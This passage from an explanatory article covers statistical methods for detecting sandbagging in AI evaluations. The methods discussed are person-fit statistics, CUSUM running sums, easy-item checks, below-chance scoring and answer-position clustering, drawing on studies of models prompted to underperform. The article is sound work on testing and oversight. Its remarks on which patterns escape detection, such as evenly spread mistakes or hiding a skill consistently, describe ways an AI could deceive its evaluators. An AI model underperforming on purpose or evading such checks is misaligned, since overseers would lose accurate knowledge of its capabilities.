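C⁺ₖ = max(0, C⁺ₖ₋₁ + (X − P) / N)

where N is the number of items in the test. A second sum, with min in place of max, does the same for unexpected failures. The tester flags the model if either sum passes a limit.

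Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 items. If it passes the first ten and fails the last ten, the sum for successes reaches 0.25 and the sum for failures reaches −0.25. If it alternates between passing and failing, neither sum moves more than 0.025 from zero. l_z doesn't distinguish these patterns. In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001), checks based on running sums like these detected more misfit than other statistics. Because these checks detect changes during the test, they would also flag an agent that was learning, and they would probably miss a model whose deliberate mistakes were spread evenly.

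A tester can also add easy items to an adaptive test to check whether a model is holding back. If a model that tries has a 95% chance of passing each of five easy items, it will fail two or more of them only about 2% of the time. If it holds back and passes each with a 50% chance, it will fail two or more 81% of the time. But with a discrimination of 1.5, an item with a 95% pass chance provides only about a fifth as much information about ability as a well-matched one, so the five easy items together improve the ability estimate about as much as one well-matched item would.

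Published results don't show how short a person-fit test can be. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut the audit from 196 items to 100, using only the plain instruction, person-fit still detected all 11 targeted runs, but the adaptive tests in the same paper have only ten items. Shortening the test should have less effect on the comparison with an earlier estimate. Ten well-matched items with a discrimination of 1.5 give a standard error of 0.42, so the typical uniform change of 1.69 would be about four standard errors, provided the earlier estimate was precise.

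### Wrong answers in the same places

Clinicians who suspect that a patient is faking a deficit sometimes use questions with two options. Someone who knows nothing should get about half right by guessing. The probability of guessing wrong seven times in a row is below 1%, so seven straight wrong answers suggest that the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them. With ten options per question, the probability falls below 1% only after 44 wrong answers in a row, so this method works for a short test only if the questions have few options.

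*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer instead, their scores fell to between 2% and 12%, which shows that they could avoid right answers.

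The third model, Llama-3-8B, did underperform, but it favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In an April 2026 follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli tested whether the content of the options caused this. He gave the models 2,000 questions in their original form and again with the options rotated, so that every option moved to a new letter.

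Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% when it was told to underperform. It then chose option E for 51.2% of the original questions and 49.9% of the rotated ones, and most of its other answers were F or G. On the rotated questions, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% of the time when it was at A. Cacioli measures the spread of answers with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model uses all ten positions equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. The model's entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was told to underperform.

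The planned test of individual questions was inconclusive. Cacioli expected the model to pick the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. The model preferred E, F and G overall both before and after rotation, but often changed its letter on a particular question.

A pattern this strong would show up in a short test. If a model normally uses all ten positions equally, the chance that at least one letter gets seven or more of 20 answers is at most about 2.4%. A model that chooses E half the time would choose it seven or more times in about 95% of tests. But some models choose one letter more often than the others even when they do their best. In the pilot study, Phi-3.5-mini chose J for 19% of its answers under normal instructions. At that rate, J would get seven or more of 20 answers about 7% of the time. It is therefore safer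 to compare a model's answers with a baseline of its own earlier choices.

This check could complement l_z, which *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* describes as most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to patterns such as always choosing the same option. But the evidence comes from one small model that followed an explicit instruction. Cacioli doesn't know how often other kinds of prompt would produce the same clustering in a model that isn't holding back. A more capable model may also underperform in a different way.

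### Real weaknesses and hidden skills

Person-fit analysis counts uneven performance as suspicious, even though diagnostic tests are designed to find it. A model that really cannot do arithmetic fails easy arithmetic items and passes harder items on other subjects. If the tester calculates P from a single ability, l_z may flag this model even though it is not holding back.

The tester can calculate P from the skill profile instead. Once the profile records arithmetic as missing, the failures are expected and the false alarm goes away. But a model that hides its arithmetic by failing every item that needs it gives the same answers, gets the same profile and also passes the check. The answers from that one test therefore cannot show whether a model lacks arithmetic or is hiding it.

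Inconsistent answers within a skill are more revealing. Suppose a model fails three items that need only arithmetic but passes three longer problems that need arithmetic and chart reading. If the probability of a slip is 0.1 and that of a lucky guess is 0.2, a model that can read charts but lacks arithmetic would produce this pattern about 0.4% of the time, and a model with both skills would produce it 0.07% of the time. A model that lacks arithmetic would fail all six items 26% of the time. The mixed pattern fits neither profile well, so the tester should look into it. The model may have failed deliberately, but the short items might also have a confusing format or a wrong answer key.

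Ordinary models often have uneven results even within one subject. Luo and colleagues calculated person-fit separately for each of 11 medical topics, so differences in skill between topics couldn't explain the improbable patterns they found. Weak models with these patterns tended to correctly answer three or more items that fewer than 20% of models passed.

False alarms matter most when few models hold back. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models selectively hold back, and person-fit catches 90% of them with a 10% false-alarm rate. It would flag 45 of those 50 models but also 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the flagged models would be holding back. The false-alarm rate could also be higher for a new kind of model, because the audit set its cutoff using 171 models from the same group used to calibrate the items.

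The audit didn't include models trained to hold back, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models prompted to do so may be easier to catch than ones that scheme. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues concluded that their testers could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from harmless ones. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test to tell holding back from incompetence by behaviour alone, but it uses a simple theoretical model, and Cacioli describes the approach as untested on real systems.

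A tester who gets a flag should therefore investigate before concluding that the model is holding back. The tester can give the model new items on the same skill to see whether the odd pattern repeats, or change the consequences of a high score, as researchers did with OpenAI's o3, to see whether the model's answers change too.
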